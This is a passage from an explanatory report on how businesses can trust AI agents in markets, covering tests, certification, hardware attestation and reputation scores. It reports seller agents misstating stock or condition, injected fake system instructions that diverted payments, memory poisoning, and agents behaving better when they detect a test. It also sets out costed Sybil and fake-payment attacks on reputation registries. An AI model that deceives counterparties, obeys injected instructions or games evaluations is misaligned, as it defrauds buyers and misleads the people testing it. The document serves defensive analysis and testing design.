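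But joint tests are hard to arrange. The sandbox needs a simulated warehouse, or nobody can tell whether the delivery dates are false. The agents have to interact over long periods, because some problems develop slowly. Reid and colleagues say that environments hosting agents from several independent organisations are an active area of research. The supplier also has to agree to take part. By the logic of the lemons market, a careful supplier should welcome a cheap test that helps it stand out. But even an honest supplier may refuse for fear that repeated trials would reveal its lowest price, and a dishonest one could submit a better-behaved version of its agent.

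Without a joint test, the manufacturer has to test its purchasing agent against stand-ins for the sales agent, which means guessing how the sales agent would behave. Reid and colleagues suggest using a range of plausible counterparties, which could include other copies of the company's own agent. These copies are especially poor at exposing weaknesses, since they run on the same model and may share its blind spots.

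### What simulated markets have found

Researchers have built whole markets of stand-in agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Microsoft with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customers wanted restaurant meals or building work. Each had a short list of required items and features, and a purchase that missed any of them was worth nothing. The agents could search, exchange messages, make and receive offers, and pay.

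The customer agents were too quick to accept an offer. They chose the first one they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Bansal and colleagues report that being first gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but the ratio was only about 4.5 in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The agents also made worse purchases when they had more sellers to choose from. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

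In other runs, businesses tried to manipulate the customer agents with invented awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors, or text disguised as system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the manipulator. These models date from 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents. A manufacturer could still use the experiment as a template for testing its own purchasing agent. If the agent favoured the first offer, the manufacturer could have ordinary software collect quotes until a deadline and then show them all to the model at once.

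Each purchase in Magentic Marketplace stood alone, so no seller had to keep track of what it had already promised. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026), by a different team, added this requirement. It simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents bought and sold goods for 30 days, with inventories taken from a public sample of eBay listings. The team then copied the market and ran each copy for seven more days, with one of five models controlling the same 20 agents. These agents received one of three sets of instructions: ordinary ones that told them to be truthful, the same ones plus sales targets and deadlines, or the same ones plus orders to exploit other traders. Testing each model with each set of instructions in three starting markets took 45 runs.

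The simulator records what every seller owns, so Wang and colleagues could check the sellers' claims in a way that no real buyer can. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. In many cases the seller had promised one item to several buyers. Sales targets and deadlines made this more common, with attempts rising from 71 to 107, although nobody had told the agents to break any rules. Even an honest supplier's agent may therefore promise a manufacturer stock that it has already promised to another buyer.

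A failure this frequent is easy to find. If a buyer could check 20 independent deals with a failure rate of 15.4%, they would find no failures only about 4% of the time. But a test under one set of instructions may reveal little about how an agent behaves under another. The table shows this for the share of agreed deals that went through with unavailable or overstated goods.

| Model in control of the seller | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit others |
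|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally reliable. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate the condition of only two items. After the operator's instructions changed, GPT-5.4 tried to do this with 677 items. A buyer who had tested the agent under the ordinary instructions would have had no warning, because only the instructions had changed, and the buyer cannot see them.

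The platform's own figures would not have revealed the cheating either, because it recorded 86% of agreed deals as completed under ordinary instructions and 83% under instructions to exploit. *Position* (2026), a paper on behavioural testing, argues that measures of success can hide how an agent achieved it, and these figures support that argument. When choosing an agent for work that matters, users should therefore look at tests of how it behaves as well as how often it succeeds.

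Wang and colleagues also estimated earnings if buyers who inspected the goods before confirming a purchase always noticed such problems and refused the item. Instructions to exploit others raised a tested agent's average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 without this assumption, but made almost no difference with it ($17.65 and $18.18). These figures are a best case for inspection, since real inspections miss things and the market sold used consumer goods rather than steel brackets.

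Simulations can also compare market rules. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a design in which each seller privately chooses the true quality of its goods, the quality it advertises and whether to offer a warranty. Buyers learn the true quality only after they have paid. An experimenter can change a rule, keep the goods the same and see whether sellers become more honest. The manufacturer could use such a trial to decide whether to insist on a warranty, though the result would apply only to the extent that its simulated suppliers resembled real ones.

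### Attacking one's own agent

The manufacturer has the most control when it tests its own system. Reid and colleagues recommend that testers play the part of a counterparty and attack the purchasing agent. A tester might hide instructions in a product description, reopen an agreed price, or invent a competing buyer to create urgency. The manufacturer can run these attacks at full order size, because the orders are not real, and it can see from the logs why an attack worked.

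The purchasing agent may also behave better when it detects a test. To check for this, the manufacturer can use what Reid and colleagues call a honeypot evaluation, running the same negotiation several times and changing only one statement in the agent's instructions, such as whether it is under evaluation or in live use. If the agent gives away more when told it is in live use, the other test results are too favourable. The manufacturer would need the supplier's help to test the supplier's agent this way, because the supplier controls that agent's instructions.

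In containment testing, a tester takes the place of the language model inside the purchasing agent and tries to do as much damage as possible with the agent's tools. The tester might try to place an order above the spending limit, send confidential drawings to an outside address or pay an unknown account. If the limits hold against a hostile person, they should also hold if a sales agent persuades the model to do something foolish, so the test does not depend on how the model tends to behave. The test cannot rule out an attack that nobody has thought of, but a spending limit in ordinary software has far fewer ways to fail than a language model, so testers can test it more thoroughly. A dishonest sales agent might still persuade the model to place a bad order within the limit.

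## Certificates and proof that the tested agent is the one in use

A manufacturer cannot run thousands of trials on every supplier's agent, and few suppliers would let it read the agent's instructions and logs. A third party could do this work once and issue a certificate that many buyers rely on. The certificate needs to state who issued it, which agent and version it covers, what standard the agent met, for what uses, and on what date. For the bracket supplier, a testing company might certify that version 4.2 of the sales agent met a published standard for accurate quotes on 3 March, for orders of stock parts up to $50,000. If the certificate left out the version, the manufacturer could not tell whether the supplier had replaced the agent since March. If it left out the uses, the supplier could earn it with an agent that answers questions about opening hours and then show it to a buyer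 placing a $40,000 order.

An issuer can sign a credential without ever seeing the agent work. The manufacturer, for example, can sign one that lets its purchasing agent spend $40,000 without testing whether the agent spends money well. An audit opinion is an auditor's judgement of an organisation's controls (its rules and safeguards). The auditor can attach reservations to it, whereas a certifier either grants or refuses a certificate. A rating, such as a credit agency's grade for a bond, places something on a scale and has no pass mark.

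### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme written for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Many require paperwork, such as a written plan for security breaches. Six require outside experts to test the agent at least every three months. The testers try to manipulate the agent and look for harmful replies, replies outside its scope, invented facts, misuse of tools, and any further risks that the certificate holder has listed.

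AIUC described its certification process in its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Outside auditors accredited by AIUC check the certificate holder's controls, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the point of view of Schellman, the first accredited auditor. AIUC first looks for gaps in a company's safeguards and helps the company close them. It then attacks the agent with realistic threats, and the auditor reviews the evidence. Most companies need four to eight weeks.

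According to Sensiba, another auditing firm, the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. An auditor could therefore find an instruction to cheat on large orders in the sales agent's code or configuration, which the manufacturer's small trial orders would not reveal. This works only if the instruction is there on the day of the audit.

CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG put one of its agents through more than 900 tests for AIUC-1, and that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. If all 900 had been independent trials for the same fault, a clean result would put the failure rate below about 0.33% with 95% confidence. But the tests covered several kinds of failure, and if there were five kinds with 180 tests each, the limit for each kind would be about 1.7%. The testers were also trying to provoke failures, so their results do not measure how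 often the agent fails in ordinary work.

The most relevant tests for the manufacturer are those for invented facts and for deception, which AIUC-1 counts as a harmful output. But the supplier, as certificate holder, draws up its own list of risks, so false delivery dates may get no special attention unless the supplier includes them. A buyer who relies on a certificate should ask the supplier to include them.

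AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a certificate ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. Holders sometimes claim more, as when Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, announced that its certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes work. The evidence would support the narrower claim that certain agents met the AIUC-1 criteria when AIUC and its auditors examined them. A certificate also does not extend to everything its holder sells. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), an entry in a public register, describes AIUC-1 as covering "a specific AI system or product".

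The certificate holders that KPMG names include Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable, which all sell AI software. Suppose a parts supplier rents a certified sales agent from a vendor of this kind, writes its own instructions and connects the agent to its own stock database. The manufacturer then deals with a configuration that AIUC may never have tested. AIUC warns that a provider's certificate does not show that a customer has set the system up properly.

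### Certifying a company's processes

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To be certified, a company has to show policies, assigned responsibilities and procedures for handling risks. Sigman describes the standard as complementary to AIUC-1, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers the whole organisation while AIUC-1 covers a particular deployment. KPMG holds both certificates.

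A supplier could earn the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if its sales agent often gets delivery dates wrong, because the auditors examine how the company finds and corrects errors, not how many the agent makes. The certificate is still some evidence of how the supplier handles complaints. It may also stay informative for longer than test results for the agent, because a company's procedures usually change more slowly than its prompts.

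National accreditation boards check the companies that issue ISO certificates. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from India's board, NABCB, requires a certifier to have an enforceable contract with each client and to keep its own authority to refuse or suspend a certificate. AIUC-1 lacks this outside supervision, as AIUC accredits its auditors itself. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that calling AIUC-1 a "standard" therefore rests on AIUC's own authority.

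### When a changed agent needs a new certificate

Reid and colleagues divide an agent into three parts: the model, the harness (which runs the cycle of planning, acting and observing) and the scaffold (additional software such as tools and memory). The supplier can change any of these, as well as the instructions and the data the agent reads, without changing the agent's name. A certificate tied only to the name therefore can't show that the agent in use is the one that was tested, but a certificate that lapsed with every change would rarely stay valid for long.

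A buyer needs to know whether the certifier's evidence still applies after the agent changes. AIUC suggests to the Financial Stability Board that a change is "material" if it could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a safeguard, the approved uses or an earlier conclusion about the system. It recommends repeating only the affected tests if the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

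When a supplier moves an agent to a new model version, the certificate should be suspended until the certifier has tested the agent again. The model writes every reply, so the supplier can hardly show that any part of the agent's conduct is unaffected. In BazaarBench, even GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 behaved very differently once they had instructions to exploit other traders, so test results for one version can be a poor guide to the next. However, under this rule a supplier may delay adopting a better model to avoid paying for new tests.

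A certifier cannot judge an edit to an agent's prompt by its size. A supplier might rewrite a page about public holidays without affecting anything the certifier tested, or add one line that tells the agent to cheat on large orders. One solution is to freeze the instructions about conduct and let the supplier freely edit only facts such as prices and opening hours. The editable fields should accept only numbers and fixed choices, because a free-text field for "delivery notes" could contain a new instruction. Zhu and colleagues explain that language models process instructions and other text together and may treat data as commands.

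An agent's growing memory changes with every deal. Most of what it stores is harmless, such as a delivery address, but it might also store a note that a certain buyer never inspects its deliveries. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers planted false entries in an agent's long-term memory, which changed its later behaviour when particular triggers appeared. The certifier cannot approve each entry, but it can test the agent with a range of memories, including hostile ones, and certify the rules for what the agent may store and for how long. The certificate should then lapse if the supplier changes those rules, but not each time the agent stores something new. A supplier could also start every deal with an empty memory, which is easier to certify but loses what the agent has learned about its regular customers.

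AIUC-1 leaves each certificate holder to judge whether its own changes are material between AIUC's tests. The holder must document which changes need approval and name the person who approves them. The standard's examples include a different model, material changes to the main prompt, and changes that move test results by 10% in either direction. A serious change could fall below that 10% threshold. If 20 of 1,000 test questions involve orders above $10,000, an agent that starts to cheat on all 20 would score only two percentage points lower.

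### Proving which software is running

Rules about changes to an agent do little good if the supplier can break them in secret. AIUC-1 mentions code signing and cryptographic checksums, which can reveal altered software, but it makes them optional, and in any case they help the certificate holder check its own system. Hardware attestation would let the manufacturer check the sales agent from outside, using a processor that can measure the software it loads and sign the result.

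1. The certifier computes a digest of the software it tested, as an agent can for a signed order, and publishes it with the certificate. The digest covers the program, the fixed instructions and, if the supplier runs the model itself, the model's files.
2. The supplier starts the agent in a protected area of a server's memory, which the server's other software cannot read or alter. The processor computes a digest of what it loads there. This is the measurement.
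3. The purchasing agent sends a random number that it has never used before, so that the supplier cannot reply with an old report.
4. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, the random number and a public key that the sales agent has just created inside the protected area. It signs the report with a private key that belongs to the chip.
5. The purchasing agent checks that a genuine chip from a known maker signed the report and that the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the measurement with the certifier's digest.
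6. For the rest of the deal, the purchasing agent accepts only messages signed with the key in the report. Otherwise the supplier could run the certified agent on one server and negotiate with a different agent on another.

If every check succeeds, the manufacturer knows that it is dealing with the software the certifier tested, and it doesn't have to read the supplier's instructions, which the supplier may want to keep secret. But attestation adds nothing to the certifier's findings about how the agent behaves. If the certified agent gives wrong delivery dates 5% of the time, attestation confirms only that the manufacturer is dealing with that agent.

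The measurement also covers only what the processor loads at the start. The agent's memory grows afterwards, and the stock database is usually on another machine. If the stock figures are wrong, the agent will quote false dates even though nobody has altered it.

Many agents call a model over a network from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic instead of running their own. The measurement then covers the supplier's program, which may contain the model's name but not the model, so it stays the same if the provider changes the model behind that name. To detect such a change, the model provider would have to attest its own servers too, and the supplier's program would have to check that proof before using the model.

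A digest doesn't show whether a change is important. Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions produces a new digest, and so does adding an order to cheat. The certifier therefore has to approve each new version and publish its digest. Otherwise, an honest supplier would fail the check after a routine security update.

The supplier may also attack the hardware. Researchers have extracted signing keys from server processors by attaching equipment to the machine's memory. A supplier with a server in its own office has the physical access this requires. If the server is in a large cloud company's data centre, the supplier has much less opportunity to tamper with it, but the manufacturer has to trust the cloud company.

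### When the supplier pays the certifier

Certifiers usually earn their money from the companies they certify. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. A company that seeks AIUC-1 certification chooses which of its systems to submit and which auditor to use, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. According to Sigman, AIUC also helps companies fix their safeguards and then tests the result, which creates another conflict of interest.

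Suppose a certifier makes $30,000 a year from a supplier whose agent should fail. If exposure would cost the certifier $400,000 in damages and lost business, and the chance of exposure is 5%, the expected cost of passing the agent is $20,000, so the certifier gains by passing it. If the chance rises to 10%, the expected cost is $40,000 and the certifier does better to refuse. Defences of the system rely on making exposure either more expensive or more likely.

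AIUC's founders argue that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This argument works well for accidents, if AIUC bears enough of the losses itself, but it is weaker for fraud. Insurers do not normally pay for a policyholder's deliberate wrongdoing, so a supplier whose agent cheats as instructed might cost AIUC nothing in claims. The manufacturer may also struggle to recover its loss from the certifier, since the certifier's contract is with the supplier.

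Public registers can help expose unreliable certificates. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists AIUC-1 certificates in its register, so buyers can check that a supplier's certificate is genuine. But buyers cannot tell from a list of successful companies whether a certifier ever refuses anyone. To compare certifiers, they would also need to see refusals, withdrawals and later incidents.

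Random re-checks can catch a supplier that submits one agent for testing and uses another for business. If the supplier knows when the next test will take place, it can bring back the certified version in time. Testers can prevent this by posing as ordinary buyers. If the supplier uses an uncertified agent for a quarter of its customers, and any tester who meets this agent can identify it, the chance that four visits a year all miss it is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. With 12 visits, the chance falls to about 3%. These figures assume that the supplier can't recognise the testers, so they need to look like real customers and occasionally buy something.

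Buyers could also pay for the certificate. Ten manufacturers that use the same parts supplier could share the cost of an audit and choose the auditor themselves. AIUC supports such pooled arrangements for financial institutions. In an open market, though, each manufacturer would prefer to let the other nine pay, and no authority can collect the fee.

AIUC may be coming under more outside supervision. In October 2026 it announced an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026). The AICPA also governs SOC 2, a widely used audit report on service companies' controls, and could apply the accounting profession's independence rules to the new certification. Those rules have not removed the basic conflict of interest in accounting, where companies also pay their own auditors.

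AIUC acknowledges that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence", a problem that more certifiers would help with. If the same company tested two certified suppliers' agents in the same way, a fault that the tests missed in one may also be present in the other, so the manufacturer may not avoid it by choosing the other supplier.

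## Reputation built from past dealings

A manufacturer that doubts the certifiers can ask the supplier's other customers how their orders went. If those customers publish reports that any buyer can read, the sales agent acquires a reputation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history of reliability. It contrasts this with trust, which is private and depends on context, since each buyer sets its own threshold for each task. Two manufacturers can therefore reasonably make different choices based on the same record. The record may be good enough for $500 of shelf brackets but not for brackets that hold a 300 kg pump above a walkway.

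Customers' reports describe real orders, so a sales agent can't earn good ones by behaving well only in tests. The reports can also cover far more deals than the manufacturer could afford to try itself. But the manufacturer has to rely on the honesty of reviewers it doesn't know.

### Turning reports into a score

The Beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002, reduces a record to one number. With *g* good reports and *b* bad ones, it is:

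(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

The formula in effect adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one to every record, so an agent that nobody has rated scores 1/2, and an agent with 20 good reports and no bad ones scores 21/22, or about 0.95. The name comes from the beta distribution, which shows how plausible each possible success rate is given the reports. If all success rates seemed equally likely before any reports came in, the score is the chance that the next order goes well, provided that the reports are honest and the next order resembles the earlier ones.

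An agent with 209 good reports and nine bad ones scores 210/220, which is also 0.95. But the longer record is much firmer evidence. Under the formula's assumptions, a buyer can be 95% sure that the first agent succeeds more than 87% of the time and the second more than about 93%. One more bad report would lower the first agent's score to 0.91 and leave the second's at 0.95. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell these agents apart, so the number of reports has to appear beside it.

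Chard, Ellerm and colleagues built Cairn, a service where agents rate tools, data sources and other agents (*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, 2026). Cairn starts from the Beta score, discounts old reports, and computes a confidence value of *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the amount of evidence left after discounting. The lower the confidence, the more Cairn pulls the published score towards 0.5. Twenty fresh good reports give a confidence of 0.87 and a published score of 0.90. A single report of total failure gives a new agent a confidence of 0.25 and a score of 0.46, so one hostile reviewer can do little harm. An unrated agent has a score of 0.5, but its confidence of zero distinguishes it from an agent with a long but mediocre record.

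### Weighting reports by who wrote them

The Beta score gives the same weight to a report from a new account as to one from an established toolmaker. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed for file-sharing networks in 2003, gives more weight to reporters who have good reputations themselves.

1. Each participant subtracts its bad dealings with every other participant from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
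2. It divides each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to 1. If a toolmaker has a balance of 30 good dealings with the supplier and 70 with everyone else, the supplier's share is 0.3.
3. The supplier's standing is the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the standing of the participant that gave it.
4. Everyone's standing depends on everyone else's, so a computer starts from rough values and repeats the third step until the numbers settle.
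5. In each round, a fixed fraction *a* of all standing goes to a few participants that the network trusts in advance.

The last step limits how much standing a ring of fake accounts can gain when its members praise one another. Let *I* be the standing that outsiders pass into the ring in each round, and *T* the ring's total standing. If the ring's members give all their shares to one another, then *T* = (1 − *a*) × (*T* + *I*), so *T* = *I* × (1 − *a*)/*a*. The ring therefore has no standing if outsiders pass it none. With *a* at 0.2, the ring's total standing is four times what outsiders pass into it each round, however many members it has.

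EigenTrust has drawbacks for a buyer of brackets. A supplier's standing is its share of the total trust in the market, not an estimate of how often it delivers on time. Because negative balances count as zero, a customer whom the supplier cheated 50 times affects its standing no more than one that never dealt with it. A supplier that ships good brackets gains influence as a reviewer, even if it judges others badly or dishonestly. Somebody also has to choose the participants that everyone trusts in advance, which is difficult in a market without a common authority.

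### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for keeping such records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can add an entry for a small fee, and nobody can quietly delete one. The standard went live on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, in January 2026. It defines three registries:

- The **identity registry** gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The number is a token that its owner can sell, so a supplier could buy an identity that already has a good record.
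- The **reputation registry** stores feedback. A reviewer submits a number and up to two labels for what it measures, and can link to a file with proof of payment or details of the task. The reviewer can later mark the entry as revoked, but the entry stays visible.
- The **validation registry** is for independent checks of an agent's work. A checker might repeat the work with its own money at stake, or supply a hardware attestation.

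Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied how people use the standard on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, the three blockchains with the most activity. They collected every entry in the identity and reputation registries from launch until 13 May 2026, along with the linked files, fees and related payments. The sample contains 173,473 agents. They found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains, so the part of the standard meant for high-stakes deals was missing.

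| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with no link to a description | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records with neither payment proof nor a task link | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
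| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing suspected Sybils | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registered agents are placeholders. Even on BNB Smart Chain, where most have a valid file, very few list a service that a buyer could use. The same description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) reports the same pattern among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, which their owners registered in under eight hours. Of these, 7,856 had no link to a file, and only 72 of the other 2,144 links led to a usable description. A single address wrote 645 of the 980 feedback records about these agents.

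Some reviewers might have paid for a service without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked which reviewers on Base had ever sent a payment of the kind that agents there commonly use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. The test was lenient, because it counted payments to anyone, not just to the agent under review.

To find suspected Sybils, the team traced each reviewer's account to the account that first funded it, and flagged reviewers who shared a source. This can produce false alarms, since two strangers may have withdrawn money from the same currency exchange. But some groups' behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a single contract. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them did nothing afterwards.

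On Ethereum, fake praise seems to be more common among the agents that buyers would consider. Suspected Sybils had rated 81% of the rated agents that offered a service, compared with 26.4% of all rated agents. Among service-offering agents that had other feedback left, removing the suspect ratings lowered the typical agent's score by 15.9 points.

These findings come from a young market with very little trade. The median agent on Base with payments that the team could trace had received 70 cents in total, so honest customers had little to review. Registries for parts suppliers with real orders would probably attract more honest reports, but a good score there would also be worth far more to a cheat.

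### A Sybil attack on the supplier's score

Suppose the sales agent has completed 20 orders and received 8 good reports and 12 bad ones. Its Beta score is 9/22, or 0.41, and the manufacturer requires 0.95. The supplier's operator creates 238 accounts and uses each to post one good report. The score becomes (8 + 238 + 1)/(258 + 2) = 247/260, which is exactly 0.95.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the median cost of a fake rating at $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, using measurements by Xiong and colleagues. The whole attack, aimed at winning a $40,000 order, would therefore cost about $13 on Ethereum or 64 cents on Base. Showing the number of reports beside the score now helps the supplier, because 258 reports look like firm evidence. The operator could also spend about five cents on Base for 20 fake bad reports against a rival, which would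 cut the score for a perfect record of 20 orders from 0.95 to 0.5.

The reputation registry's built-in average is even easier to manipulate, because it accepts numbers of almost any size. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would cut the average of the most-rated agent in their sample, which has 1,552 reports, from 99.9 to zero. The standard's designers warn against averaging everyone's feedback and expect buyers to choose which reviewers to count. A manufacturer new to the market has no good way to choose, and services that rate the reviewers do not yet exist.

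In simulations by Chard and colleagues, Cairn worked well despite reviewers who gave honest agents the lowest score, as long as those reviewers were a minority. Once they approached half of all reviewers, Cairn wrongly flagged nearly every honest agent. An operator that can add reviewers for less than a cent each can easily make its own reviewers the majority.

### Tying reviewers to verified principals

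ERC-8004 forbids an agent's owner or operator to rate it, but the operator can evade this by opening another account. Xiong and colleagues recommend capping the influence of each principal instead of each account, and extending the ban to everything the owner controls. If every reviewer had to prove which company it acted for, the supplier's 238 accounts would be treated as the supplier itself, and their reports would be void. If the registry also kept one record per principal, the supplier could not escape its 12 bad reports by registering a new agent.

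The operator could respond by registering shell companies. If each costs $150 to set up and verify, 238 of them cost $35,700, almost as much as the manufacturer's monthly order. But fooling a buyer that accepts a score of 0.8 would take only 43 companies, at a cost of $6,450. The supplier could also reuse the same companies to promote its next agent. Identity checks would not catch real customers who praise the supplier in return for a discount.

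This defence also needs an issuer that can verify companies, and agents have no widely trusted one. Grouping accounts by the source of their money removes the need for an issuer, but an operator that knows the rule can evade it by funding its accounts from several exchanges. Honest reviewers also have a reason to object to verified names, because public reports under those names reveal their suppliers to competitors.

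### Accepting only reports tied to a payment

A registry could instead accept a report only after confirming that the reviewer had paid the agent's registered account before writing it. ERC-8004 currently has a field for proof of payment, but nobody checks what reviewers enter. On Base, reviewers claimed proof of payment in 770 records, and 92.6% of these records came from suspected Sybils, the same rate as among records with no evidence.

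A verified payment can come from a fake sale. The supplier's 238 accounts could each pay the sales agent $100 for brackets that never ship. The supplier would get back its own $23,800, minus transaction fees. If a marketplace took a 2% commission, the attack would cost $476, a small price for a $40,000 order.

The defence becomes much stronger if reports also count in proportion to the amount paid, as Xiong and colleagues suggest. Each fake report would then need a $40,000 payment and an $800 commission to match a genuine report on a $40,000 order, so 238 of them would cost $190,400 in commission. But honest companies would have to pay the commission too, and an open market has nobody to collect it.

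Payment checks work better against slander. To post a false bad report about a competitor, a supplier would have to buy something from that competitor and would not get the money back.

Payments can also be hard to match to agents. Xiong and colleagues found 669 records on Base that named a specific payment, but 668 of those payments went into one shared escrow account, which holds money for many agents until they finish their work, so the payment alone did not show which agent had earned it. A parts supplier that sells on invoice and receives bank transfers would leave no trace on a blockchain, so its bank or customers would have to supply the proof.

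### Limiting exposure through a trust network

AgentValve makes fake praise useless for obtaining money. It handles payments between agents and blocks any that existing relationships cannot support. Each relationship has a capacity, the amount of money one agent trusts another with. A payment needs one or more chains of relationships from buyer to seller with enough spare capacity along every link.

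Suppose a toolmaker and a foundry have dealt with the bracket supplier, and each trusts it with $10,000. The manufacturer has never met the supplier but trusts the toolmaker and the foundry with $15,000 each. It can send the supplier up to $10,000 through each of them, or $20,000 in total, so AgentValve would refuse the $40,000 order.

The supplier's 238 accounts do not affect this limit. The supplier can use them to declare millions of dollars of trust in one another, but every chain from an honest buyer must enter the group through the toolmaker's link or the foundry's. Honest buyers can therefore have at most $20,000 in total at risk with the group at any moment. Zhang and colleagues call this cut-bounded exposure, after "cut", the term for a set of links that separates one part of a network from another.

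When a payment goes through, AgentValve reserves the capacity it used, so no other payment can rely on the same trust. The buyer's report then decides what happens:

- After a good report, the capacity becomes available again, and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller worth the amount of the payment.
- After a neutral report, or none before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again but no new link appears.
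- After a bad report, the capacity is gone for good from every link in the chain.

A new seller starts with no links. It can buy one from a trust root, an agent that the system's founders have chosen as honest, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A cheat that pays $1,000 to join can at first steal at most $1,000, so joining to steal brings no immediate profit. An honest supplier pays the same fee and is unlikely to spend $40,000 to qualify for a first order of $40,000, so it would have to start with small orders and earn larger links.

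Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network of 1,055 participants derived from real Ethereum transactions, to which they added as many as 10,000 Sybils. The amount at risk did not change, whereas it grew in proportion to the number of Sybils under two simpler policies, one that counted good reports and one that added up their reported value. The team also proves this bound mathematically, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software follows its rules.

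The bound limits losses at any one moment but not over time. If a fault in the steel shows only after the reporting deadline, AgentValve treats the buyer's silence as neutral and restores the capacity, so the supplier can sell faulty brackets again. Good reports also raise the limit, so a supplier can deal honestly until it qualifies for larger orders and then cheat.

Honest companies may find the network too sparse to use. In the Ethereum test, 44% of sampled payments were impossible under any routing because the participants did not trust one another with enough money. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments succeeded when the system could combine several long chains. The bracket supplier might face the same problem as the Ethereum participants if it shares no trading partners with the manufacturer. AgentValve also assumes that its trust roots are honest, so it depends on a kind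 of small authority that open markets lack.

### When criticism goes missing

A reputation score can be too high even if every report behind it is honest. Suppose the sales agent handles 80% of its orders well, and its customers' purchasing agents report 90% of the good orders but only 30% of the bad ones. Out of 100 orders, the registry receives 72 good reports and six bad ones, so 92% of the reports are good. Collecting more reports under the same conditions doesn't correct this figure, but it does make buyers more confident in it.

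Agents might plausibly pass on praise more readily than criticism. A manufacturer gains little by warning its competitors about a bad supplier, and may fear worse terms from a supplier it has criticised. Language models also tend towards sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to make agents reluctant to challenge a request. It might also soften their reviews, though this is conjecture. The scores in ERC-8004 cannot show whether agents favour praise, because so many of the scores come from suspected Sybils.

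A registry that records how many orders took place can at least show how many went unreported. In the example, 22 of the 100 orders produced no report. The success rate is therefore between 72%, if all of those went badly, and 94%, if they all went well. A careful buyer would use this range instead of the 92%.

Criticism can also be hard to find once written. Cairn lets an agent describe a task and returns the tools or data sources whose past reviews match the description. Chard and colleagues tested this with 894 recorded tasks, checking whether the tool or source actually used appeared in the first five results. It did 65% of the time overall, but only 34% of the time when its reviews were mostly negative, compared with 72% for the rest. Reports of failure resemble a task description less closely than reports of success do. A purchasing agent that searches for "steel brackets, four weeks"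 could therefore miss warnings about a supplier, and should look up the supplier by name before ordering.

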